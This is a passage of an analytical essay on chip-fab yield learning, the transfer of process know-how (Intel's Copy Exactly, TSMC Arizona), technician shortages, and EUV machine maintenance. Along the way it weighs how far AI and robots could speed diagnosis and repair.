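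The 70% is also ambiguous, because Tan did not say whether it was functional yield (the share of chips that pass basic tests), parametric yield (the share that also meet their speed and power targets), or the share that Intel can sell. 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) noted the omission and added that the industry usually means functional yield. In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) had reported a market rumour of 85%. Tan's figure four months later was lower, so the rumour was either wrong or about a different measure.

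TSMC and Samsung rarely publish wafer yields, so there is no good figure to compare with Intel's. The available comparison is for packaging, the step that joins finished chips together. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) cites press reports that put the yield of Intel's EMIB packaging at 90% and that of TSMC's CoWoS at 98%. These figures don't measure how many chips on a wafer work.

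Intel's next process, 14A, seems to be going better. Intel plans early production of its own chips on 14A in late 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, Zinsner said that Intel had not brought defects down this quickly since its 22-nanometer process, which was at the same stage around 2010. According to the article, Intel may not count defects the way it did then. 14A also builds on the two technologies that were new in 18A, so some of its good start may come from problems that engineers already solved on 18A.

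### What AI does in fault-finding

Software is already good at sorting defects by type. Kaushik cites neural networks that classified public wafer maps with 96% accuracy, and *SemiFA* adds language models that write the failure report. One agent describes the defect, a second combines tool data with similar past cases to suggest causes, a third rates the severity, and a fourth proposes changes to the recipe. The system takes 48 seconds per report, and its image classifier correctly labeled 92.1% of 140 test images.

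The test was easier than real fab work. Three of the nine defect types existed only as computer-generated pictures. A language model wrote the reference reports, and another scored the system's suggested causes, so the scores measure how convincing a diagnosis reads, not whether it is correct. The system's 48 seconds cover only the reviewing and writing, which Kaushik estimates otherwise take up to several hours per case. The laboratory still has to cut into the chip and photograph it.

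Tracing a defect back to the step that caused it is harder. In *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) worked with the histories of 787 wafers from a research fab in Albany, New York. They trained a model to predict a wafer's defect density from the tools, recipes and times in its history. They then fed it one wafer's history step by step and watched for jumps in the prediction. In one bad wafer, two jumps coincided with unusually long waits at certain tools. A bare surface can react with the air while it waits, but Miyaguchi and colleagues offered the waits only as potential causes.

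Idé and Miyaguchi later changed how the method assigns blame to each step. The first version in effect treated all the steps still to come as blank, which can distort the scores. The new version estimates the best result the wafer could still reach before and after a given step, and attributes the difference to that step. Chess programs judge a move similarly, by how much it worsens the best position the player can still reach. Both papers state that diagnosis across a whole fab still depends heavily on manual analysis by experts.

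Software has trouble tracing low yield to particular steps, partly because each wafer takes its own route through the tools. Miyaguchi and colleagues point out that sometimes only one wafer goes through a given set of conditions. Chance also misleads the software. If it compares each of 1,000 steps with the yield and uses the usual 5% threshold for significance, about 50 harmless steps will appear to affect yield. Engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabs Begin Ramping Up Machine Learning* worried about models that would link yield to the day of the week, and most of the experts agreed that only about ten input settings usually matter in a model. The article forecast that machine learning would add "a few percentage points of yield".

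In the one published trial at a large chipmaker, the available records limited language models more than their reasoning did. Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, built an agent that could search the German company Infineon's past failure cases and internal wiki. They tested it on 15 questions in more than 2,000 runs, and the best version averaged 3.6 out of 5, with a language model as the judge. That score is out of date because they used Mixtral and Llama 3, which are now far behind the best models. But they also found that the clarity of the question and the presence of the answer in the records made more difference than the agent's design, and even a stronger model can't retrieve a diagnosis that isn't in the records.

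### What faster analysis buys

Suppose a wafer spends 90 days in the fab and engineers then need 14 days to find the fault and decide on a change. Each cycle takes 104 days, so they can complete 3.5 cycles a year. If AI cuts the analysis to one day, each cycle takes 91 days and they can complete four a year, a 14% increase. Instant analysis would raise the gain only to 16%, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

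The gain depends on how long the analysis originally took. For a fault that takes 45 days to diagnose, cutting the analysis to one day gives 48% more cycles. In either case, the wafer's 90 days in the fab make up most of the remaining time, and a fab would gain more by shortening those.

### Learning more from each wafer

AI could also learn more from each cycle, and Intel's experience supports this. Only about six 104-day cycles fit back to back between March 2025 and November 2026, yet Tan reported gains every month. Monthly gains are possible because a fab starts new lots all the time, and engineers can apply a fix to every wafer that has not yet reached the faulty step. They can work on many faults at once, each on its own schedule, and AI could let them work on many more.

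How much this helps depends on what the engineers do with the wafers. A common method is the split test, in which half the wafers in a lot get a new recipe and half get the old one. If yield varies between wafers with a standard deviation of s percentage points, and each half has n wafers, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s × √(2/n). Detecting a true difference d at twice that error requires n = 8s²/d² wafers per half. If s is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 8 wafers per half, which fits into a single lot, while detecting a 1-point gain takes 200 per half.

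AI could do a lot here by planning tests that use the same wafers to evaluate several changes. Testing ten changes separately, with 400 wafers each, would use 4,000 wafers. Engineers could instead test all ten on the same 400 wafers by applying each change to a different random half. This works cleanly only when the changes don't alter one another's effects, which is hard to guarantee in a process where so many steps interact.

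Better sampling might save even more time. Inspection tools check only some of the wafers, and software can choose which ones to inspect or estimate a measurement from a processing tool's sensor readings. If a fault arises on day 20, engineers lose 70 days if they learn of it from the final test on day 90, but only five if an inspection catches it on day 25. Some faults, however, can't be detected until the chip has enough wiring to carry a current.

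Engineers can also run wafers through only part of the process, for example just the wiring layers, and have results in weeks. They miss any fault that depends on the steps they skipped. Or they can give a lot priority, so that it goes to the front of every queue. If a priority lot took 45 days instead of 90, a fab with one-day analysis could complete nearly eight cycles a year, more than twice as many as at the start. However, every priority lot makes other lots wait, so a fab can run only a few. (In the 1970s IBM ran an experimental line that finished wafers in about a day, but the chips were far simpler.)

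None of these methods helps much when one fault hides another. If a fault ruins nine chips in ten, engineers have few working chips in which to notice a subtler problem, and they may not find it until they have fixed the first. Five faults, each hidden by the one before and visible only at the final test, need five full cycles. AI can run many investigations at once, but these must happen in sequence, so cutting analysis from 14 days per cycle to one shortens the total only from 520 days to 455.

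AI may also produce more ideas than a fab can test. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, describes this problem in chip design, where an agent can generate more versions of a circuit than the checking software or the engineers can examine. The number of candidates then rises while the number of accepted changes falls. The backlog could be worse in a fab, where changes have to be tested on wafers.

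### Experiments compete with production

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields in chip fabs rose because of deliberate work to improve them. Many early studies of manufacturing had instead treated learning as a by-product of volume, with costs falling as a factory made more units. Hatch and Mowery also found that new processes slowed the improvement of existing ones, because debugging the new ones took scarce engineers away. If AI took over much of that debugging, a fab could introduce a new process without neglecting the old ones.

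Experiments to raise yield also use up production capacity. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models a factory that has to divide its time between experiments and production. Early experiments cost more in lost sales because chips sell for the most early in a ramp, but they are also worth more because what engineers learn improves every later wafer. In a fab that runs 15,000 wafers a month, one 400-wafer test takes up nearly 3% of a month's production. Such a test is expensive for Intel, which said in July 2026 that it could not keep up with demand.

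Even a good change may be worth postponing, because every change disrupts a process that the staff have only begun to understand. *The Copy Exactly Ramp-up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2003) showed that a factory can do best by delaying changes when it starts with little knowledge, learning is difficult, the product has a short life and demand is growing steeply. Most of these conditions hold for AI chips today. AI would make learning easier, and fabs might then find it worthwhile to make changes sooner.

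## Transferring know-how between people and sites

A chipmaker that has debugged a process in one fab usually wants to run it in others. Companies do a good deal more to transfer a process than send the files and buy the same tools, and their methods give a rough idea of how much fab skill is tacit, meaning not captured in documents.

### Intel's Copy Exactly

Intel used to let engineers improve a process while moving it to another fab. The receiving fab could buy newer tools, switch suppliers and adjust recipes, and managers were satisfied if the finished chips met their targets. For chips with features one micrometre (1,000 nanometres) wide, the first new fab roughly matched the yield of the research line. The second and third fabs made more changes and needed several months of emergency work to catch up. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new fab and a new product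 for three months, and yields took about a year to match. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) concludes from the one-micrometre experience that uncontrolled engineering changes can limit output during a transfer.

For the 0.5-micrometre generation, Intel used a method it called Copy Exactly. The new fab had to copy everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless that was physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. Some engineers asked whether they could use a different pump with fewer bends in the vacuum line if the pressure matched. Intel said no, because the pressure could still differ when settings changed or as the pump aged.

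Engineers then compared the two sites at four levels:

1. what goes into the tool's chamber, such as gas flows, temperatures and power
2. what comes out of each step, such as the thickness of a film
3. how small test structures, built by several steps together, behave
4. how the finished chips perform

If a statistical test found a mismatch, the engineers had to trace it to its cause. They could not compensate by adjusting something else, such as lengthening an etch to make up for a thick film, because the adjustment might change a quantity that nobody was measuring.

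Many of Intel's engineers disliked Copy Exactly. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk transcript from Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader recalled that 21 people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on the idea. The leader told them they could, but that the leader had 22 votes. Intel's fabs ended up with the same paint and floor tiles as well as the same recipes. According to AP's *When Intel says 'Copy Exactly,' it means it* (2006), Intel was unique in working this way.

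By Intel's own account, the method worked. Two new fabs matched the research line's yield, and by 1998 Intel considered it routine to get a match from the first test wafers. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, the engineers had few differences to check and traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe. However, Intel had no comparison group and was improving in other ways in the same years.

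Copy Exactly makes sense only if engineers don't know which details matter. At one point the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect on a process. The original fab had a hose of the right length by chance. So part of what makes a process work isn't tacit knowledge, because no person has it, but copying still carries it over.

AI could help with this kind of transfer. Software can compare the settings, parts lists and sensor readings of two fabs far more thoroughly than a team of auditors can, and it would probably have caught the typing error at once. But it can compare only recorded information, and few people would think to record the length of a hose.

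### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC had to move a process to Arizona with a largely new workforce. The US government announced the $12 billion fab in May 2020, and construction began in April 2021. That year TSMC flew about 600 American recruits to Tainan to train at its most advanced volume fab, typically for one to two years.

The news site Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees about the training. The Americans said they mostly watched and rarely got to handle a problem themselves. Nearly all communication was in Mandarin or Taiwanese, and the Taiwanese colleagues who were supposed to help were often too busy to translate. Staff could not upload work documents to Google, so one engineer copied Chinese text into a handwriting-recognition program. Dozens of trainees quit before the training ended. A language model running on the company's own servers could now do much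 of the translation, but it would not give trainees the practice they lacked.

In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced a second fab and raised the investment to $40 billion. The first fab was due to start making 4-nanometer chips in 2024, and the second 3-nanometer chips in 2026. Seven months later, on TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chairman Mark Liu said that production at the first fab would move to 2025 because too few workers had the expertise to install equipment in a chip fab. He said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train the local ones. Construction unions complained of safety hazards and questioned whether the shortage was a pretext for bringing in cheap labour. The unions and TSMC reached an agreement late that year.

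By early 2024 about 2,200 people worked at TSMC's Arizona site, roughly half of them sent from Taiwan. The fab began running engineering wafers that April. In October, *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The figure came from a webinar participant relaying remarks by Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business.

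TSMC now dates high-volume production at the first fab to late 2024, roughly the year it originally planned. The second fab slipped further, from 2026 to 2028. After American customers asked for more chips, TSMC moved the date up in January 2026 to the second half of 2027 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). In October, it moved the date up again, to the third quarter of 2027, and said that crews were already installing tools (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

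If TSMC keeps to that date, the second fab will go from tool installation to volume production in about a year. The first took at least 15 months, counting from July 2023, when installation was already under way. The crews have presumably learned from the first fab. But the second will have taken nearly five years from the start of construction, compared with about three and a half for the first, and its schedule has depended on demand as well as the crews' skill.

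TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, as part of a plan that has grown to $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The first fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab now contributes to profits. The third is due to receive its tools in September 2027.

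Good yields haven't made the overseas fabs as cheap to run as those in Taiwan. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang expected new overseas fabs to reduce gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later. In 2023, Liu attributed the higher costs to smaller fabs, more expensive supplies and a less developed supplier network, none of which depends mainly on what the staff know.

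### Whether the knowledge moved, or only the people

TSMC's experience in Arizona gives some support to the view that fab skill is largely tacit. The company had the recipes, the documents and the money, but it still trained hundreds of Americans in Taiwan for a year or more and brought about a thousand of its own staff to Arizona. The trainees' main complaint was that watching others solve problems had not taught them to do it, which is close to what Polanyi wrote about medical students.

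On the other hand, the fab reported better yields than Taiwan's only six months after its first engineering wafers. That should have taken much longer if the skill depended on a community of engineers and suppliers in Tainan. The skill seems to transfer well as long as the people who have it go to the new site.

The four-point lead is weak evidence, however. Cassidy didn't give the chip size, which a proper comparison needs, and early production may have run on new tools with hand-picked staff. TSMC also had a reason to sound confident, because its $6.6 billion American grant was not yet final. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much the American engineers had learned, because so many of their colleagues were Taiwanese. A better test would be the yield after most of the Taiwanese staff have gone home, which TSMC hasn't published.

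Arizona also received processes that TSMC had already debugged. TSMC's 3-nanometer process was in volume production with good yield by July 2023, four years before the Arizona fab is due to start using it. Intel's 18A process was new, and Intel struggled with it for more than a year in its own fabs with its own engineers. Transferring existing knowledge is probably much easier than discovering new knowledge.

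Slow transfer does not prove that the missing knowledge is tacit. At one micrometre, Intel's know-how failed to transfer even within the company. Tacit skill may have played some part, but Intel fixed the problem largely by forbidding changes. In Arizona, some of the friction had causes other than missing know-how, including the labour dispute and different ideas about working hours. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, once said that a machine that breaks down at one in the morning is fixed by two in Taiwan, but not until the next morning in the United States, because of a difference in who will come in at night.

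TSMC could move its know-how only as fast as it could move and train people. An AI system that had learned the same things could work at ten new fabs on the day they opened, but it could learn some of that know-how only from people who work with their hands.

### Technicians

Technicians maintain and repair a fab's tools, and the industry expects to run short of them, by 90,000 according to the consultancy McKinsey. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* cites another McKinsey estimate, covering workers of all kinds, that the United States and Europe would each be short 100,000 and Asia-Pacific more than 200,000 once all the planned fabs are running. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ 6,000 people directly, an average of 2,000 each, so 100,000 workers would be enough to staff 50 such fabs.

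These forecasts assume that the planned fabs open, but some will open late or not at all. They also take little account of what would happen if companies raised wages or trained more people. Quick-start courses for entry-level technicians take eight to ten weeks, certificates take up to a year, and an associate's degree, the usual full qualification, takes two years. TSMC doesn't require a college degree for its technician jobs in Arizona and offers free training.

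An engineer who builds AI systems at a Samsung fab in the United States argues from these training times that the supply of technicians is not a hard limit. The engineer contends that more money would ease the shortage, that AI could ease it further by improving courses and teaching more people at once, and that training people would be faster than building millions of robots. This is persuasive for a single fab, because a fab takes about four years to build and ramp up, and a company that starts training when construction begins has time to spare.

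The argument is weaker for an industry that is growing very fast. Suppose the number of technicians grows by a fraction g each year, and each needs T years to become fully competent. If nobody leaves, then

share of technicians who are fully competent = 1 / (1 + g)^T

If a workforce grows 10% a year and new workers take two years to become competent, 83% of workers are competent at any time. If the workforce doubled every year, only 25% would be, and they would have to do the difficult repairs while teaching everyone else. TSMC had a similar problem in 2023, when it flew in experienced tool installers to cover a shortage. If AI guidance cut the time to competence from two years to six months, 71% of the workers would be competent even with the workforce doubling every year.

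### What AI guidance has shown so far

The evidence that AI can shorten training that much is still mostly vendors' claims. Purdue University is spending $100 million on a cleanroom that can train only ten students at a time. The software company Dassault Systèmes has built a virtual copy of it, so students can learn the layout and the steps on a laptop before they go in. A Dassault executive told Semiconductor Engineering that students who do this learn faster and are more productive in the real cleanroom, but gave no figures.

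Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of AI guidance for fab technicians. A company could run one fairly simply by assigning technicians at random to work with or without the software, giving them the same repairs, and comparing how long each tool stayed down and whether it then passed checks with test wafers. Guidance would probably help most with facts, such as which of two similar seals belongs in a chamber. It's harder to see how it would teach the feel of the work, except by prompting people to practise.

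Fabs have made more progress in recording what engineers know. The software company Tignis sells a system in which experienced engineers write down the rules they use to spot trouble and add comments explaining them. If a rule triggers ten years later, after its author has retired, the engineer on duty can see what the author was worried about. Infineon's assistant, which searches past failure cases, works from similar material, and both systems capture relational knowledge.

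Companies may also be able to record manual skill by having experts teach machines instead of writing manuals. Mikko Urho, chief executive of the simulation company Visual Components, told Semiconductor Engineering that at some companies senior welders now program the welding robots, and that they make the best programmers because they know the process. Their programs preserve part of a skill that the companies had never documented. Unlike welding, however, repairing a fab tool often isn't repetitive.

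Using AI to transfer know-how depends on honest records. Five former American employees told Rest of World that TSMC engineers sometimes falsified or cherry-picked data to please managers or to be done with a task. TSMC did not respond to the site's questions. If the allegation is true, an AI system trained on such records would learn partly from false or selective data, and would need independent wafer measurements to correct for it.

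## Installing and maintaining lithography machines

Chipmakers train technicians for most of their tools, but they rely heavily on the manufacturer for lithography machines. ASML engineers install the machines, work shifts in customers' fabs and repair what breaks. About 10,000 ASML customer support employees maintain thousands of machines around the world. The EUV machines need the most attention. ASML builds only dozens of them a year, so the number of advanced chips the industry can make depends largely on how well the installed ones are maintained.

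### What wears out, drifts and gets dirty

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. A generator shoots tin droplets, each much thinner than a hair, through a near-vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light, and other mirrors direct it to the mask and then to the wafer. The mask and wafer sit on separate moving stages, which must stay synchronized to within a few nanometres.

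According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, a set of articles about the company's work, ASML chose this type of source partly because it promised less downtime for maintenance. The latest commercial sources still hit 60,000 tin droplets a second, or about 5.2 billion a day. Hydrogen gas in the chamber removes most of the leftover tin, but some settles on the collector. If the collector lost 0.01% of its reflectivity for every billion droplets, it would lose about 1.6% a month.

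The rest of the optics lose most of the light. Even a good EUV mirror, with more than 100 thin layers, reflects only about 70% of it, so about 3% is left after ten mirrors (0.7 to the power of ten). If each of those ten reflected 1% less than when new, the wafer would receive nearly 10% less light, and every exposure would take longer.

Brighter sources will probably need more cleaning. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, four times as powerful as the 250-watt one that made volume production possible in 2018. To reach that power, it raised the rate to 100,000 droplets a second. If each droplet dirtied the collector as much as before, the loss in the example above would rise from 1.6% to 2.6% a month.

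Other parts fail in their own ways:

| Part | What goes wrong | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | The nozzle clogs or the tin runs out | Swap the generator |
| Collector mirror | Tin builds up on the surface | Clean it, and eventually replace it |
| Laser | The beam drifts off the droplets | Realign it |
| Stages | Position sensors drift; cables and hoses wear | Recalibrate, or replace the part |
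| Wafer clamp | A stuck particle lifts the wafer slightly | Clean the clamp |
| Mask and mirrors | Heat from the light distorts them | Correct for it in software |
| Pumps and seals | Parts wear and let in gas | Replace them |

Software already handles most of the heat correction, and ASML wants AI to predict the mask's distortion sooner and more accurately. People still have to clean and replace parts by hand.

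### From delivery to production

ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart and flies it to the customer. The machine weighs about 180 tons. Before it arrives, the fab needs cranes and connections for power, cooling water, hydrogen and vacuum.

Engineers place the main modules in the cleanroom, usually with the laser on the floor below, and connect them. They pump out the air and wait for the inner surfaces to release absorbed moisture, because water vapour absorbs EUV light and can damage the mirrors. Then they start the light source, align the optics and calibrate the stages. To show that the machine meets its specification, they print test patterns and measure the sharpness of the lines and the overlay, which is how accurately one layer lines up with the one beneath. The chipmaker then runs test wafers with its own masks and recipes and compares the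 results with those from its other machines before using the new machine for production.

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer who doubts that technicians are a hard limit on fabs estimates that a lithography machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including set-up in the fab. Set-up alone therefore takes roughly three or four months. These figures are only a rough guide, because the engineer found no single consistent source for the assembly time, though the figures matched personal experience.

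A large fab buys many lithography machines, and each takes a few months to install. If each of 20 machines occupied a crew for four months, five crews would need 16 months to install them all, and ten crews would need eight. More crews, whether people or robots, could cut the total to four months but no further, because much of the work on each machine has to happen in order and some of the time is spent waiting.

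ASML seems to think it can teach the hands-on work fairly quickly. Its 2026 job advertisement *Field service engineer*, for a post in Leixlip, Ireland, requires a degree in a subject such as physics or mechanical engineering and no more than two years of experience. The recruit installs, repairs, upgrades and maintains EUV machines in shifts of more than 12 hours. Candidates also need legal clearance to work with technology under American export controls.

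### From alarm to restart

If the stage that carries the wafer starts to miss its position by a few nanometres, the machine may raise an alarm and stop, or the fab's staff may notice that the layers no longer line up.

First-line engineers go to the machine, collect data and check the most likely causes. Edison Alameda, who works in second-line EUV support in Chandler, Arizona, told ASML that he studies the sensor data remotely, coordinates the next steps and explains them to the customer. He asks for more time on the machine only when he can justify it, because the customer may prefer to keep printing wafers. His day starts at seven with a report on what went wrong in the previous 12 hours and what the night team did about it. If the first-line team can't solve the problem, specialists in one part of the machine step in. Alameda specializes in positioning, which includes both stages. The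 next level of support is ASML's regional network.

Once the engineers know which part has failed, they order a replacement, often from a warehouse near the fab. ASML meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. If the part sits inside the vacuum, the engineers let in gas, open the machine, replace the part, close the machine and check for leaks. Then they pump the chamber down again and wait for the temperature to settle. Parts vary slightly, so they measure how the new one behaves and adjust the machine's settings to match. ASML's engineers print test patterns to check that the machine is back within its specification. The fab's own lithography engineers run test wafers and decide when production can resume.

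In Alameda's experience, engineers resolve about 95% of issues locally, but the other 5% could cause nearly half of the downtime. If a local fix takes four hours and an escalated one takes 72, then out of 100 issues, the 95 local ones cause 380 hours of downtime and the other five cause 360. People on site or nearby make the local fixes, so the 95% figure doesn't show how much of the work software could do.

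ASML says downtime can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros a minute. At €3,000 a minute, a day of downtime would cost €4.3 million. Bahadur, Somani and Carey, summarizing a workshop at the industry association SEMI, put the cost of unplanned downtime in chipmaking at up to $1 million an hour, or almost $17,000 a minute.

This example uses invented durations to show where AI could help. Suppose a fault takes six hours to diagnose, the part takes 12 hours to arrive, the swap and pump-down take 12, and recalibration and test wafers take six, for a total of 36 hours of downtime. Instant diagnosis would cut that to 30. If software predicted the failure a week ahead, engineers could diagnose it and get the part while the machine was still printing, cutting the downtime to 18 hours. Prediction saves three times as much downtime as instant diagnosis here, mostly because the part arrives before the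 machine stops.

Maintenance matters to fabs because it affects availability, the share of time a machine is ready to work. At 90% availability, a machine loses 876 hours a year. Raising a fleet of 100 machines from 90% to 93% would add as much output as buying three more machines for about $1 billion.

Chipmakers are spending more on the machines they already own. ASML's sales of service and upgrades, which it reports together as Installed Base Management, were €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of its revenue (ASML, 2026). That was 32% more than the €2.10 billion it reported for the same quarter a year earlier (ASML, 2025). Repairs probably explain only part of the increase. When ASML announced its third-quarter results in October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that upgrades of installed machines had been surprisingly strong, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt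 Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). An upgrade can take days or weeks of the same hands-on work as a repair.

### How far AI has taken over diagnosis

Lithography machines produce a lot of data that software can use. ASML says its systems contain more than 100,000 sensors and actuators (parts that move or adjust things). It uses AI to predict failures and diagnose faults. Chatbots help engineers search its knowledge base, and it is developing agents that look for root causes. Another system of agents updates more than 90,000 work instructions, which about 15,000 engineers use.

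Even so, ASML writes that newer and more complex systems such as EUV "still rely heavily on human expertise", and that engineers check the AI's output against physical rules. ASML doesn't explain why, but plausibly it's because it has sold fewer of these machines, so there are fewer past failures to learn from. It also keeps changing the design, so an old fault record may describe a part that no longer exists.

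Having so many sensors can also mislead, because some signals will look suspicious purely by chance, as they do when software searches a thousand process steps for the cause of low yield. Bahadur and colleagues report that speakers at the SEMI workshop considered purely statistical AI unreliable at finding root causes and argued that fabs need models of cause and effect. An engineer who knows that a cooling valve can't affect the laser will ignore the valve's signal, and a language model trained on ASML's manuals could presumably do the same.

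AI looks likely to take over this part of the job fairly soon, because the work consists of reading logs, recalling similar cases and proposing the next test, and ASML has records from servicing machines for many chipmakers. However, customers guard the data from their wafers, which ASML's engineers sometimes need. Alameda said he had to respect the sensitivity of that information when building his case. Some tests also need the machine itself, and the customer has to agree to give up time on it.

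Fab managers spend 40% to 70% of their time on unexpected equipment failures, according to the workshop summary. Better predictions could turn many of those emergencies into planned jobs, but someone would still have to do them.

### Robots that repair tools

Maintenance robots have advanced furthest with etch tools. In December 2024, the toolmaker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile base that cleans etch chambers and replaces the parts that the plasma wears away. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024) explains that a human operator controls the robot and that the fab doesn't need to send in a team of technicians.

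The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Dextro was already working in several advanced fabs, servicing 50 to 100 chambers that need maintenance every month, or 600 to 1,200 jobs a year. It also reported that the robot installs consumable parts more than twice as accurately as people do. Both claims seem to come from Lam. Young Ju Kim, a Samsung vice president in charge of memory etching, praised Dextro's "error-free maintenance" in The Robot Report and said that it helped yield, but did not say by how much. More accurate placement should help the chamber behave the same way after every service, but none of these accounts shows how often a Dextro job has to be redone.

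*Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Samsung had set up an organisation to develop robots for its fabs and would probably start with preventive maintenance, the routine servicing that engineers do before anything breaks. The Korean newspaper ETNews reported in December that Samsung would use robots for fab work that still needs human hands. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also working together on charging standards for mobile robots, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026). Shared charging standards would let one robot work in many fabs but would not improve its dexterity.

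GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that gave up on the most advanced chips in 2018, has more experience with walking robots. It has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, for over four years at its plant in Vermont. Spot inspects equipment but doesn't repair it. GlobalFoundries staff told Boston Dynamics in an interview that fitting sensors to every piece of equipment in such a large plant would cost too much, so they send one set around on a robot. At the company's site in Singapore, two Spots have walked about 900 kilometres through the subfab, the floor of pumps and other support equipment. They have made more than 90,000 inspections, and 99% of their missions succeeded. These figures come from the companies, as reported in The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026).

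In 2027 GlobalFoundries will also start field tests of Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. The Korea Daily calls the company the first chipmaker to test humanoids, so their use in fabs is still at an early stage. Nobody knows yet which jobs Atlas will be able to do in a fab, and GlobalFoundries doesn't make chips with EUV, so the trial won't involve the machines that matter most for AI chips.

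A 99% success rate is fine for inspection, since a robot that misses a reading can go back for it, but it might be far too low for repairs.

### Whether a fab would let a robot near an EUV machine

The Samsung engineer thinks that fabs will refuse humanoid robots until the robots have proved much more reliable than people. For example, a robot could confuse two very similar seals and put the wrong one into a $300 million machine. The losses would be enormous, so a robot would need at least months of testing first. Even perfectly reliable robots would raise production by less than 1%, by reducing scrap and improving yield.

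A badly seated seal or a fibre left on a mirror is a worse problem than fitting the wrong seal, because nobody notices it until the machine is running again. A robot can scan the code on a seal's packet to check that it is the right one, and people mix up seals too.

Reliability also has to be weighed against speed. Suppose a botched repair keeps the machine down for two more days, which costs €8.6 million at €3,000 a minute, and that people botch 0.5% of repairs while a robot botches 1%. The extra 0.5% would cost about €43,000 per repair on average, as much as 14 minutes of downtime. The robot would therefore still be worth having if it finished each repair a quarter of an hour sooner.

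If a mistake ruins a mirror and stops the machine for three months, the same gap in error rates would cost about €1.9 million per repair, and the robot would have to save almost 11 hours each time to break even. A fab therefore has good reason to use robots first for frequent jobs in which mistakes are cheap to fix, and to keep people on the optics. Samsung's plan to begin with preventive maintenance is consistent with this.

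Proving reliability is the harder problem for EUV. A robot that makes a mistake in a share p of its jobs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n jobs without one. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, a fab needs to see about 3/p jobs in a row without a mistake, or 600 jobs for an error rate of 0.5%. A robot that services 50 to 100 etch chambers a month could do that in six to twelve months, in line with the engineer's estimate. But in a fab with 20 EUV machines, where a particular part needs replacing perhaps twice a year on each machine, 600 replacements would take 15 years.

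Pooling data across fabs would shorten that a lot. With 300 machines, the same 600 replacements would take one year, and ASML is better placed than any single chipmaker to collect the data. Robots could also practise on a mock-up or a decommissioned machine, and in simulation, which speakers at the SEMI workshop described as the way to train and check them before they reach the fab. A mock-up can show that a robot seats a seal properly, but it is less good at reproducing the stuck bolts and stiffened hoses of a machine that has been running for three years.

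The estimate that robots would add less than 1% to production seems too low for lithography, because it counts only scrap and yield. If faster repairs raised a machine's availability from 90% to 93%, it would print 3.3% more wafers, and the whole fab would produce more where lithography limits its output. But robots would have to save that time on the hands-on work, because they can't speed up the pumps or the test wafers.

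### Redesigning the machine for the robot

A good reply to the reliability argument is that ASML could build a machine that a robot less dexterous than its engineers can service. Engineers would divide the machine into modules that slide out along rails, with connectors that fit only one way and codes that a robot can read. The robot would replace a faulty module with a tested one, and people could repair the faulty one later on a workbench, where an extra day doesn't cost millions.

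People in chip factories used to carry wafers between tools in open cassettes. When the industry moved to 300-millimetre wafers, it agreed on a standard sealed box and a standard door on every tool, which made it practical for automatic carriers to take over nearly all the transport. The three memory makers' work on common standards for robots looks like an early attempt at something similar.

ASML already builds its machines from modules and organises its specialists by module. But an EUV machine tolerates much less error than a wafer box. A new collector has to line up with the droplets and the rest of the optics, so the machine would still need the same recalibration after a swap. Each extra connector in the vacuum could also leak. Chipmakers dislike changes to a tool that works, and many would want to requalify their processes on a redesigned machine.

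A redesign would also do little for the EUV machines already in fabs, which will keep running for many years. Any new design would take years to arrive. ASML shipped its first prototype EUV system in 2010, and volume production did not start until 2018. trend.at reports that some ASML customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Most of those machines will probably still need people to service them.

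## Producing lithography machines and building fabs

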